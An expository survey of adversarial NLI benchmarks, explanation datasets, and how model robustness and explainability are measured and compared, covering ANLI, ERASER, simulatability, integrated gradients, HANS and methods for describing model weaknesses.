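Newer benchmarks have used explanations written by specialists. For GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions from 2023, experts wrote each question and an explanation of its answer. Other experts answered the question, then read the explanation and commented. They got 65% right, or 74% excluding clear mistakes that they recognized afterwards. An explanation makes it easier to tell whether the expert or the answer key is wrong.

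Humanity's Last Exam, from 2025, is closer to adversarial data collection. Contributors supplied a written rationale with each answer, and a question went on to human review only if leading models had failed it. A model that answers correctly will appear to fail if the answer key is wrong, so this filter lets through questions with wrong answer keys as well as hard questions. In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organization, compared the answers and rationales in chemistry and biology with the scientific literature and estimated that published evidence directly contradicted about 29% of them. An auditor who has a rationale can look for the false step instead of solving the whole problem again.

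Models are a cheaper source of explanations than annotators. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues found that only about 60% of a GPT-3 model's explanations were plausible and also supported the label it had chosen. The models in *LiTEx* are newer, but they still missed much of the variety in human explanations. *LiTEx* mapped explanations by similarity of meaning and checked whether the human ones fell within the area covered by a model's. Given just the item and its label, GPT-4o covered all the human explanations for 1.9% of items and at least one for 21.6%. Adding the list of reasoning types to the prompt raised these figures to 10.7% and 56.1%.

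The map is a crude measure because reducing meaning to two dimensions distorts distances, and the models tested date from 2024. *LiTEx* also cites work by Chen and colleagues in which model-written explanations helped estimate the distribution of people's labels for an item. Such explanations can be good enough for that purpose even if they poorly reflect how people reason.

### Who collects error explanations?

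The rationales in GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam justify answers, as do the explanations in e-SNLI, CoS-E, LiveNLI and VariErr. No current benchmark appears to collect separate explanations of why a particular model failed. Among these studies, Nangia and colleagues came closest by asking writers what makes a question challenging, but the writers had no model to observe and could only guess at difficulty in general.

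The remedies for label explanations would need some changes to work for explanations of model errors. A second person could discard filler and vague guesses, but would need access to the model to test a specific one. Two different reasons for a label can both be good, but two guesses about an error often conflict, so the purpose of collecting several would be to test them against each other. Guesses that fail the test would make useful negative explanations, because they record what people wrongly expect a model to find difficult.

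## What it means for a model to be as explainable as it is robust

Kiela and colleagues hope for models that are at least as explainable as they are robust. That could mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Reading | What to compare | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation: robust models tend to be more explainable | Many models, each measured for both properties | No correlation, or a negative one |
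| Effect of robustness: making a model robust makes it more explainable | One model with and without robustness training | Explainability stays the same or falls |
| Effect of explanations: training on explanations improves both | One model trained with and without explanations | Either property fails to improve |
| Comparison: explainability is never lower than robustness | Two scores for each model, on a common scale | One model with the lower score in explainability |

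The wording best fits a comparison between explainability and robustness, but the context suggests a claim about the effect of explanations, since Kiela and colleagues were collecting explanations and hoped to use them to improve models. Or they may simply have meant that explainability shouldn't be neglected.

Evidence for one reading may not support another. Larger models might do better on both measures, which would produce a correlation even if robustness had no effect on explainability. Training on explanations might raise a model's robustness from 30 to 60 and its explainability from 10 to 20 on a common scale, which would improve both but double the gap between them.

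The vocabulary is also confusing. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that papers on explanations use "robustness", "stability" and even "fidelity" for the same property, namely how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Here, "robustness" always refers to the model's answers.

### Measuring robustness

One measure is accuracy under attack. An attack A alters an input x in a way that should leave the label y unchanged, and the score is the share of altered inputs that the model still gets right:

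accuracy under attack = share of examples for which model(A(x)) = y

*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) adds sentences such as "The tea looks horrible" to favorable reviews of a beer's appearance. It measures the drop, which is accuracy on the original inputs minus accuracy under attack. Readers need the accuracy under attack as well as the drop, because a model that falls from 50% to 48% has a smaller drop than one that falls from 90% to 80% but is much less accurate under attack.

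The other measure is accuracy on a later adversarial round. If a model has trained on rounds one and two, researchers test it on the examples people wrote for round three. Human writers find weaknesses that no automatic attack would test for, but their examples depend on the model they were trying to fool.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to the whole method of testing models on examples that a target model gets wrong. They argue that a new model can do well on such a test by making different errors from the target model instead of fewer. Suppose models A and B each get 100 of 1,000 ordinary examples wrong, and only 20 of these errors overlap. On a test made of A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 80%. On a test made of B's errors, the scores are reversed, even though the models are equally accurate. The test also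 leaves out whatever the target model already handles well, so a new model could lose those skills without anyone noticing.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this with 18 models. They used each model to filter out the examples that were easy for it, then evaluated all 18 on the remainder. Every model except the weakest fell several places in the ranking when the filter was based on the same pretrained model. With the strongest filter, no model scored above 45% on MNLI, where most had scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. The scores were so close together that a few examples could change the order. The filters also tended to keep examples whose labels annotators disagreed about.

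Phang and colleagues had much less evidence on adversarial examples written by people than on those filtered from existing data. On ANLI's second and third rounds, most of their models scored around chance, while RoBERTa-large, the model people were trying to fool, scored well below it.

Kiela and colleagues anticipated this problem and proposed attacking a mix of many architectures, each trained several times from different random starting points. They would then test new models on every past round and on good static test sets. The static sets would cover the missing skills, and the mix would make the test less unfair to any one model. Phang and colleagues agree that mixing may help with fairness, but they expect filtered sets to still have a surplus of disputed examples.

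Neither remedy covers models that don't exist yet. Nie and colleagues wanted ANLI to challenge "as yet undiscovered models and architectures", but Kiela and colleagues concede they can't guarantee this. They assume that a mix of current models approximates future ones reasonably well, provided the current models are fairly good at the task. In a keynote abstract in *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022), Bowman calls it "essentially impossible" to build a usable static benchmark this way, but accepts the method for collecting training data, finding weaknesses and comparing models live.

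The objection seems right about fixed test sets. ANLI's third round would make RoBERTa models appear less robust than they are, so a correlation measured there between robustness and explainability would partly depend on which model Nie and colleagues chose to attack.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Explainability has no single measure. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets with human highlights and proposed separate scores for plausibility and faithfulness. The simplest plausibility score compares the words a model highlights with the words a person highlights:

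overlap = (words both highlighted) / (words either highlighted)

In the SNLI pair about a man inspecting a uniform, a person might highlight "inspecting" and "sleeping". If the model highlights only "sleeping", the overlap is 1/2. ERASER counts a match only above 0.5, so this highlight narrowly fails. F1 is more lenient. It combines precision (all of the model's words are in the human highlight) with recall (the model found half of the human's words), and gives 0.67. People don't fully agree with one another either, and individual annotators' F1 against the majority averaged 0.80 on e-SNLI and 0.65 on CoS-E.

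For faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues delete words and watch the model's confidence. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original answer on the full input x, and let r be the highlighted words:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

If the highlighted words produced the model's answer, deleting them should lower that answer's probability a lot, and keeping only them should hardly change it. Comprehensiveness measures the first drop and sufficiency the second, so a good highlight has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, a sufficiency score near zero. Suppose the model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.90 on the full input, 0.35 without "sleeping", and 0.88 with "sleeping" alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.02, so the highlight is faithful to the model, even though "sleeping" alone is a bad reason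 to predict contradiction.

For methods that score every word instead of choosing some, DeYoung and colleagues repeat the calculation with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. On e-SNLI, the attribution method LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered inputs, had a comprehensiveness of 0.437, compared with 0.081 for their baseline of random word scores.

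These deletion scores are useful for comparing two explanations of one model, but much less so for comparing two models, especially when one is more robust. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, used a related score on two almost equally accurate detectors of toxic Wikipedia comments, one built on BERT and one on RoBERTa. They masked the words of each comment in order of importance until the detector's answer changed. The RoBERTa detector's answer never changed on 86% of comments, compared with 9% for BERT, so its faithfulness score was far lower (11.8 against 30.4).

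But about 91% of the comments were harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic, so the RoBERTa detector was right to keep its answer. Masking important words closely resembles an adversarial attack, so a model that withstands the attack gets a low score for faithfulness. A study that used such scores could find robust models less explainable only because of how it measured explainability.

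Developers can also manipulate the scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a wrapper that makes a model respond differently when words are missing. On one ERASER dataset, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of random highlights from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score on the task stayed at 58.2.

### Simulatability

Simulatability avoids deleting words. An observer, who can be a person or another model, predicts the model's answers with and without its explanations:

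simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

An explanation can raise the observer's accuracy by simply giving the answer away. "This is a contradiction because the man is busy" lets the observer predict "contradiction" without learning anything about how the model decides. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, correct for this. They call an explanation leaking if the observer can predict the model's answer from the explanation alone, without the input. They then calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and take the plain average:

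LAS = ½ × (gain with leaking explanations + gain with non-leaking explanations)

Suppose explanations leak in 970 of 1,000 examples, and the gain is 10 points for these and 2 points for the other 30. The ordinary gain is 9.8 points, but LAS is only 6. The drawback of the correction is that those 30 examples determine half the score, so a changed prediction on just one of them moves it by 1.7 points. This split is realistic for e-SNLI, whose explanations nearly always reveal the label. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of CoS-E explanations do too.

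Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, deal with leakage by asking the observer about a different input. The model says whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. The observer, who sees that answer in either case, must predict what the model will say about a similar patient who differs in one or two respects. Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the room for improvement:

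normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the 18 models they tested, the ordinary gain was between 3.8 and 10.8 points, and the normalized gain between 11% and 36.5%.

Normalizing matters because robust models may be easier to predict even without explanations. If a small change to the input leaves the label the same, an observer who guesses that a robust model will repeat its answer will usually be right, which leaves little for an explanation to add. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes the general point that a gain near zero can mean that accuracy was already high without the explanations.

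Suppose explanations raise an observer's accuracy in predicting outputs from 60% to 72% for a standard model, and from 80% to 88% for a robust one. The standard model has the larger gain (12 points versus 8), but the robust model has the larger normalized gain (40% versus 30%). The observer also predicts the robust model more accurately both with and without explanations, which arguably matters most to someone who has to rely on the model.

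### Two models that test for a necessary link

If a model answers "neutral" to everything, no change to the input can alter its answer, and a single sentence explains it completely. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), which presents a leaderboard system for Dynabench, included almost exactly this model as a baseline that always gave the most common label in the training data. The paper's robustness score measured how often answers stayed the same after typing errors and paraphrases. On NLI, the baseline scored a perfect 100 for robustness and 32.41 for performance, while RoBERTa scored 74.82 and 69.07.

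The constant model is robust only in that its output is stable. Its accuracy is about a third with or without an attack, and a Dynabench writer could fool it on the first attempt by writing a contradiction. This is a good reason to define robustness as keeping the right answer under attack rather than just keeping the same answer.

The explainability measures also give conflicting results for this model. Its sufficiency score is zero, which is ideal, but its comprehensiveness score is also zero, which is what a worthless highlight would get. Its simulatability gain is zero too, because an explanation doesn't help an observer who has already seen enough of its answers. A low gain can therefore mean either that a model is obscure or that it is obvious.

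The constant model is both stable and explainable because it ignores the input, so the two properties can occur together without either causing the other. This one example cannot establish a necessary link, which would have to hold for every model.

A model can be robust without being explainable as a whole. For example, a lookup table could store a billion inputs, all far apart, each with a randomly chosen label, and give any new input the label of the nearest stored one. Small changes to a stored input would never alter the answer, so the table would be highly robust, yet no description much shorter than the table itself could cover all its answers. Pointing to the nearest entry explains any single answer, but it doesn't help anyone predict the answer for a different entry.

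Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, prove that data can have a robust and accurate classifier but no small, accurate decision tree. In their example, each input is a list of d numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the label depends on whether the number of −1s is odd or even. Inputs with different labels are as far apart as the scale allows, so a robust and accurate classifier exists. But any decision tree with an accuracy of 0.5 + γ needs a size of at least γ × 2^d. For 40 numbers and an accuracy of 60%, that is about 110 billion, too large for anyone to read.

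The proof concerns decision trees, however, and "count the −1s and check whether the total is odd" is a good explanation in English. How hard a model is to explain depends partly on the form the explanation must take. The random lookup table is the stronger counterexample because no such rule describes it in any language.

Robust models can also be simple on some kinds of data. Moshkovitz and colleagues show that when a weighted sum of the features separates the two labels with a margin γ, a short points system can classify the data accurately and robustly. The number of conditions it needs grows with (1/γ²) × log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error rate, and does not depend on the number of features. So robustness doesn't guarantee explainability, but the two may still tend to go together on the kinds of data people care about, though only measurements on real models can settle whether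 they do.

### How a correlation can mislead

Here are invented scores for four models, two small and two large. One model of each size had ordinary training, and the other had robustness training.

| Model (invented) | Robustness | Simulatability gain |
|---|---|---|
| Small, standard | 30 | 12 |
| Small, robust | 40 | 8 |
| Large, standard | 60 | 20 |
| Large, robust | 70 | 16 |

Robust training lowered simulatability gain by 4 points at both model sizes, even though robustness and simulatability gain have a correlation of 0.71 across the four models. The correlation is positive only because the larger models score higher on both measures, by 30 points on robustness and 8 points on gain. It accurately describes these four models, but it would mislead someone who used it to predict the effect of robust training.

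Model size is a plausible confounder. Mayne and colleagues found that normalized gain rose steadily with size across six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise in the Gemma 3 family, but they found no clear trend among proprietary models. Differences in training data or developer skill could also be confounders.

The 4-point loss could mean that robust training made the small model's explanations worse, or that it left less room for them to improve the observer's predictions. To tell which, we need to know how well the observer predicted each model before seeing explanations. The small models' gains of 12 and 8 points are the same as those in the earlier example, where the robust model had the higher normalized gain.

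### Looking for a common scale

We can't use the invented scores to determine whether any of the four models is at least as explainable as it is robust, because the two scores for each model measure different quantities. The small standard model has 30% accuracy under attack and a gain of 12 points, but 30 being larger than 12 doesn't mean the model is more robust than explainable.

Ranking the models on each property doesn't help, because all of them could be "at least as explainable" as they are robust only if the two rankings were identical. Both rankings use the same places, so if the orders differ, at least one model must rank lower for explainability than for robustness. The large robust model, for example, is first for robustness and second for explainability.

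In Dynaboard, Ma and colleagues combine performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness into one score, which doesn't include explainability. To convert another measure into points of performance, they calculate an exchange rate. They sort the models by performance, divide the change in that measure between neighboring models by the change in performance, and average the absolute values.

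Applying the same method to the invented models, with robustness as the base, gives ratios of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. Their average is 0.47, so a point of simulatability gain is worth about 2.1 points of robustness. The small standard model's gain of 12 converts to 25.7, which is less than its robustness of 30. Adding a fifth model that scores 71 and 16 lowers the average ratio to 0.35, and the same gain of 12 then converts to 34.3. The small standard model is now more explainable than it is robust, although nothing about it has changed. Ma and colleagues present their rates as a starting point for users to adjust. These rates are fine for sorting a leaderboard by preference, but they can't establish a fact about a model.

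A more workable approach is to set a separate standard for each property based on how the model will be used. A hospital might require 90% accuracy under attack and a normalized gain of 50%. "At least as explainable as robust" would then mean that every model that meets the robustness standard also meets the explainability standard. The standards are a matter of judgment, but the claim becomes testable, because a single model that met only the robustness standard would refute it.

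### A fair experiment

The effect of explanations is the easiest reading to test properly. One would start with a pretrained model and a set of examples that people wrote against it, each with both kinds of explanation, and train five copies:

- on labels alone
- on labels and label explanations
- on labels and error explanations
- on labels and both kinds
- on labels and shuffled explanations, which belong to other examples

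The shuffled copy is the control. If it improves as much as the others, the benefit came from extra text or from practice in writing, and the content of the explanations didn't matter. The shuffling should keep each explanation with its original label. Otherwise "just because" would often appear next to "contradiction" instead of "neutral", and the control would do badly because the explanations didn't fit their labels. The copy with both kinds of explanation is trained on more text than the copies with one, so ideally each copy would have its own shuffled version with the same amount of text.

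Chen and colleagues' study is a partial precedent. They trained models with and without human highlights, then measured each model's accuracy under attack, its highlight overlap, and how much of the inserted text it highlighted. If the inserted text is "The tea looks horrible" and a model highlights only "horrible", its highlight contains a quarter of the attack. But they used highlights instead of written explanations, and the comparison had no shuffled control.

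Every copy of the model must produce explanations in the same way. If only some have been trained to write explanations, the copy trained on labels alone will seem unexplainable merely because it wasn't trained on the format. Using the same prompt for every copy would solve this for current language models, and using the same attribution method would solve it for older ones. Deletion scores are unreliable for comparing models, so the main measure should be simulatability, which is how much an explanation improves an observer's accuracy in predicting the model's output. The observer's accuracy before and after seeing the explanation should be reported alongside the gain.

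Bowman's objection suggests measuring robustness with a live contest instead of a fixed test. Writers would attack all five copies without knowing which was which, making the same number of attempts against each, and other people would verify the errors. Bowman and Dahl say that such contests could be part of a healthy system of evaluation. An automatic attack and an ordinary test set would show whether a copy had become harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary examples.

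The test set should be large and come from new writers and new source texts. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand examples, more than any ANLI test set contains. Repeating the training from several random starting points would show how much results vary by chance.

The five copies differ only in their explanations, so comparing them can't show whether robustness affects explainability. Testing that would require training a second set of five with an established method for improving robustness, and repeating the experiment at more than one model size. Comparing each copy with its counterpart trained for robustness would avoid the mistake in the invented example.

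The results would support an effect of explanations only if a copy trained on genuine explanations beat both the labels-only copy and the shuffled control on both robustness and simulatability. Higher overlap with human highlights would not be enough, because it measures only plausibility.

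## Do annotators' explanations match what the model does?

The Dynabench proposal assumes that annotators' explanations of a model's mistakes are true of that model. The closest direct test is the study by Prasad and colleagues, first released in 2020 and revised in 2021. They compared the words that ANLI writers' reasons point to with the words that influenced eight models. To do this, they scored every word of an example for its influence on the model and for its importance in the writer's reason.

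### How much did a word influence the model?

Prasad and colleagues measured influence with integrated gradients, an attribution method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes when one of those numbers changes slightly.

The gradient alone can mislead. Suppose a model's output equals x when x is between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 for any larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, which suggests that x has no influence, but the output would be 0 if x were 0.

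Integrated gradients solve this by starting from a neutral input, the baseline, and adding up the gradients on a straight line from there to the real input. For text, the baseline can be zeros in place of every word's numbers. With F for the model's output, x for the input and x′ for the baseline, the score of number i is:

score(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and zero on the second half. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is how much the output rose. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Prasad and colleagues took F to be the model's output for the correct label and used the absolute value of each word's score.

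### Turning a reason into scores

Prasad and colleagues converted each reason into word scores in three ways. Their "hard" measure gives an input word 1 if it also appears in the reason and 0 otherwise, so it misses synonyms and paraphrases. Very common words such as "the" always get 0.

For the "soft" measure, they trained another model that reads the reason along with the context and hypothesis. The model predicts both the label and whether the reason belongs to this example or a different one. The word scores come from its integrated gradients, so a word can count even if the reason expresses it differently.

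For the "expert" measure, three of the authors read each reason and marked the input words they thought its writer considered important. A word's score is the share of the three who marked it. The marking was slow, so the measure covers only 60 examples, 20 from each ANLI round. Every model got all 60 wrong.

Next, we correlate the two sets of scores. As an example, we can use the first five words of the Mora García hypothesis with invented model scores, and assume the writer had said only that the model missed the phrase "laid waste".

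| | Another | individual | laid | waste | to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the model (invented) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Matched reason | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mismatched reason | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The correlation between the model's scores and the matched reason is only 0.58, mainly because "another" influenced the model more than "waste" did.

The mismatched reason comes from a different example and serves as a control. A model might give high scores to the same positions or common words in every input, which would produce some correlation with almost any reason. In the toy case, the correlation with the mismatched reason is 0, so the final score, which Prasad and colleagues call Importance Alignment, is 0.58.

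Before subtracting, they apply the Fisher transform, arctanh(r), which stretches the scale near 1 and −1 and makes correlations better suited to standard statistical tests. They average the differences over all examples and convert the result back:

alignment = tanh(average of [arctanh(r matched) − arctanh(r mismatched)])

The transform changes nothing when the mismatched correlation is 0. If it were 0.20, the alignment would be 0.43, while plain subtraction would give 0.38.

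### Results for eight models

Six of the eight models were transformers, the design behind today's language models. These were the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The other two were BInferSent, an older kind of network that processes words in sequence, and a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. Prasad and colleagues trained each model on SNLI, MNLI, a fact-checking dataset and ANLI, using five random starting points. The alignment scores below are for the 60 expert-coded examples, and the accuracy is for ANLI's development set.

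| Model | Expert | Hard | Soft | ANLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 48.0% |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 52.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 50.5% |
| BInferSent | 0.29 | 0.14 | −0.003 | 40.0% |
| BERT-large | 0.27 | 0.15 | −0.03 | 49.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.21 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 55.4% |
| ELECTRA-large | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 58.1% |
| Bag of words | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 35.8% |

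On the expert measure, every model except the bag-of-words model scored significantly above zero, so the annotators' reasons carry some information about which words mattered. But the match is weak, since even a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the scores.

In all three transformer families, the base version had higher alignment than the large one on every measure Prasad and colleagues used. Small size alone did not guarantee high alignment, as the bag-of-words model shows. All these models date from 2020 or earlier, and the pattern may not extend to current models, which are far larger.

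### Alignment and robustness

Accuracy on ANLI can measure robustness because people wrote the examples in its development set to make a model fail. Prasad and colleagues also measured robustness with HANS, a test from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). Its examples target shortcuts such as assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor", but a model that takes this shortcut will answer that it does. ANLI is harder on RoBERTa, though, which writers targeted in two of its rounds.

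Prasad and colleagues found no significant correlation between alignment and HANS accuracy. The correlation was 0.23 for the expert measure of alignment, 0.04 for the hard one and −0.21 for the soft one. They had thought the two might rise together. People presumably don't expect a model to use the crude shortcuts that HANS tests for, so a model that relies on the words people expect should avoid them.

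On ANLI, the expert measure had a correlation of 0.42 with accuracy when all models were included, but only because the bag-of-words model scored poorly on both. Without that model, the correlation with accuracy was −0.04 for the expert measure, −0.09 for the hard measure and 0.04 for the soft measure.

The one exception came when Prasad and colleagues applied the hard measure to all of the models' errors instead of the 60 examples. Its correlation with ANLI accuracy was then 0.39, which would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. Some of this correlation must come from differences between rounds, or between training runs of the same model, because the eight models' average scores have a correlation of only 0.15. Without the bag-of-words model, that correlation is −0.46.

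The more robust models in this group did not match people's reasons any better. The evidence is thin, because there were only eight models, and training each of them five times doesn't enlarge that sample. It also bears on only one aspect of explainability. Even if annotators misjudge which words matter to a model, someone with better tools might still be able to explain it.

### Objections to the comparison

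Prasad and colleagues tested the ANLI writers' reasons on eight models they had trained themselves, rather than on the models the writers had tried to fool. They assume that the reasons don't describe expectations about any specific model, which is reasonable in a study of what people expect from models in general. But a writer could have been right about the target model and wrong about ELECTRA-large, so a low score doesn't show that the original guess was false.

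Because the study discards the signs, a model that treated "assassinated" as evidence against entailment in the Mora García example would get the same alignment as one that used the word correctly. If most reasons only defend the label, as the published examples suggest, the study mainly tests whether models respond to the words people use to justify the right answer. It provides much less evidence about annotators' guesses at the cause of an error.

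The study also covers only errors, since ANLI writers gave no reason when the model was right. Robust models might rely on the expected words when they are right and on odd ones when they are wrong, in which case their few remaining errors would make them look worse than they are. Testing every model on the same 60 examples keeps differences in the examples from skewing the comparison, but it doesn't show how a model behaves when it is right.

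The automatic measures are weak substitutes for expert judgment. Across words, the rank correlation with the expert scores was 0.24 for the hard scores and 0.14 for the soft scores, and the two automatic measures had a correlation of 0.11 with each other. The soft measure barely worked for the two non-transformer models, whose versions given the reasons got 21% and 19% right on a task with six possible answers, where guessing would give about 17%. The finding that base models beat large ones is better supported because it holds on all three measures.

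It is also hard to test whether integrated gradients identify the right words. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that separated errors in the attribution method from strange model behavior or unnatural test inputs, so they argued from axioms. One axiom is that two networks with the same output for every input should receive the same scores. They also proved that, among methods that follow a single path from the baseline to the input, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs still fix the type of method and the path in advance.

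This choice can matter a lot even in a simple case. If a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is 0 for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1. Another method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs can be changed, gives half the credit to each number. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective". A reason that mentioned both numbers would match the model better under the second method than under integrated gradients, even though the model and the reason were the same.

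### What the fourth round would have added

Prasad and colleagues all helped write the Dynabench paper, and their suggestions for future data resemble the design of its fourth NLI round. They suggested collecting separate explanations of the label and the model's error, explanations for correct answers as well as mistakes, and several explanations for each example. Kiela and colleagues asked for the first two in that round, but they don't mention collecting several explanations per example.

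Such data would let researchers keep the signs of the scores and study successes as well as errors. Using the fourth round's target models, they could also test each guess on the model it was about.

In the fourth round, annotators could use an "inspect model" view, which scores each word's influence with a version of integrated gradients. If an annotator looked up the highest-scoring words and mentioned them in the error explanation, the explanation would match the model's scores almost by construction. A fair repeat would have to hide that view from some annotators or measure influence with a different method.

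### Predicting new failures

An annotator explaining a model's error can name the right words and still be wrong about what the model did with them, so even a perfect match between words would leave the explanation largely untested. A more demanding test is to use the explanation to predict which new examples the model will get wrong.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS from an explanation of how NLI models might go wrong, the word-overlap shortcut, and added two narrower versions of it. In one, the model accepts any unbroken stretch of the premise as entailed, so "The doctor near the actor danced" seems to entail "The actor danced". In the other, it accepts any complete phrase or clause, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" seems to entail "The artist slept". They had reason to expect such shortcuts because 2,158 training examples in MNLI fit the overlap rule and only 261 contradict it.

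For each shortcut, they generated 5,000 examples where it gives the right answer and 5,000 where it gives the wrong one. A model that used the shortcut would score near 100% on the first half and near zero on the second, while one that guessed would score around 50% on both. The four models they tested, including BERT-base, almost always got the first half right and in most cases scored below 10% on the second.

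The test also showed where the explanation was too coarse. A pure overlap rule would fail equally on all of the following cases, but BERT did not. It got 0% right when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, but 39% when the premise joined two people with "and" and the hypothesis made one of them the object. With conditional sentences, it recognized 49% of the time that the "if" clause was not entailed, but it never recognized this for a main clause that looked unconnected, such as "the actor ran" in the example above.

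ANLI reasons seldom allow such a test as written. Prasad and colleagues note that the reasons concern single examples and don't state general rules. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2022) found that the reasons often contain words like "think", "know" and "confused", along with hedges such as "probably" and "could". A reason like "The system was confused" can't be used to predict which errors a model will make, because it fits any error.

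One remedy is to sort the examples into types and see whether a model keeps failing on the same types. Williams and colleagues sorted all 3,200 examples in ANLI's development sets using 40 types, such as counting, idioms and wordplay, which took one expert several hundred hours. The expert assigned a type only if a person would need that kind of inference to reach the label, so the types describe the text. They can still be used to make claims about a model, such as that it fails on counting, which anyone can test on new examples.

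Inferences involving numbers appeared in 40.8% of round one's examples, 38.5% of round two's and 20.3% of round three's. This drop is consistent with training on the earlier rounds having made the target models better with numbers. But round three also added new sources, and much of the drop may come from the texts, since numbers mattered in 39.7% of the Wikipedia examples and 3.5% of those from fiction.

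The broad types also do little to predict which examples a model will fail on. For ALBERT-XXLarge, the best model tested, the average probability of the correct label ranged only from 0.56 for "tricky" inferences, which include wordplay and unusual syntax, to 0.64 for numerical ones. When a second expert coded 300 examples, the two experts agreed on whether a broad type applied only 72% of the time on average, and only 59% of the time for "reasoning", where chance would give about 50%.

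### Checking descriptions at scale

Wu and colleagues used their tool Errudite to show the limits of the distractor explanation for BiDAF. Errudite applies an error hypothesis to the whole validation set, including the examples the model got right. *iSEA* (2022) criticizes Errudite for requiring users to think of possible causes beforehand, and instead finds groups of examples with many errors automatically. Other work, including Ribeiro and Lundberg's AdaTest (2022), builds new examples to expose weak areas. Menon and Srivastava's DISCERN (2024) describes the systematic errors of text classifiers in words.

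In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared methods that describe a model's weaknesses in words. One test was whether the model did badly on new questions that fit the description. It couldn't show whether a method had missed a weakness, because nobody knows all of a real model's weaknesses. They therefore also made up results for an imaginary model, with lower scores on ten chosen weaknesses, and checked how well each method recovered them. EvalTree, which groups questions by the skill they require and looks for groups with low scores, generally did better than two earlier methods.

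They also found that GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a group of questions about sensitive communication from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Many of those questions were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. The description of the group correctly predicted where GPT-4 would lose, but the losses reflected voters' preferences rather than a fault in the model. The same could happen on ANLI if a group of "errors" consisted of examples with doubtful labels.

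*TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison. A language model reads benchmark questions and proposes ways of sorting them, without seeing how any model answered. TIDE then keeps the proposal that best separates the questions by the tested models' results, and repeats the process within each group. Chen and colleagues used 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks to find and describe groups of questions the models did poorly on, and another 1,500 to test the descriptions.

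All five models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on the new questions in their weak groups than on the benchmark as a whole, by 1.4 to 37.9 points. The earlier methods were less reliable. With TextDiff, which asks a language model how the failed questions differ from the others, the tested model did better on its supposed weakness in 4 of 20 cases. EvalTree had 2 such cases. TIDE's groups also carried over between two related benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, with gaps of 1.6 to 11.7 points.

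When Chen and colleagues picked at random from the language model's proposals, instead of using the tested models' results to choose, the gap fell from 13.6 points to 1.5. The proposals were sensible ways of dividing up the questions, but they identified hardly any weaknesses when they weren't checked against the models' behavior. The language model had been shown no failures, and annotators who guess what is difficult for a model have usually seen only one or a few, so this result is especially relevant to their guesses.

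These descriptions can show a developer where a model fails, but not why. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 41.2 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.2, at computing with large numbers, though their overall scores on the benchmark were less than a point apart. HANS goes further, because the shortcut it tests for predicts which wrong answer the model will give.

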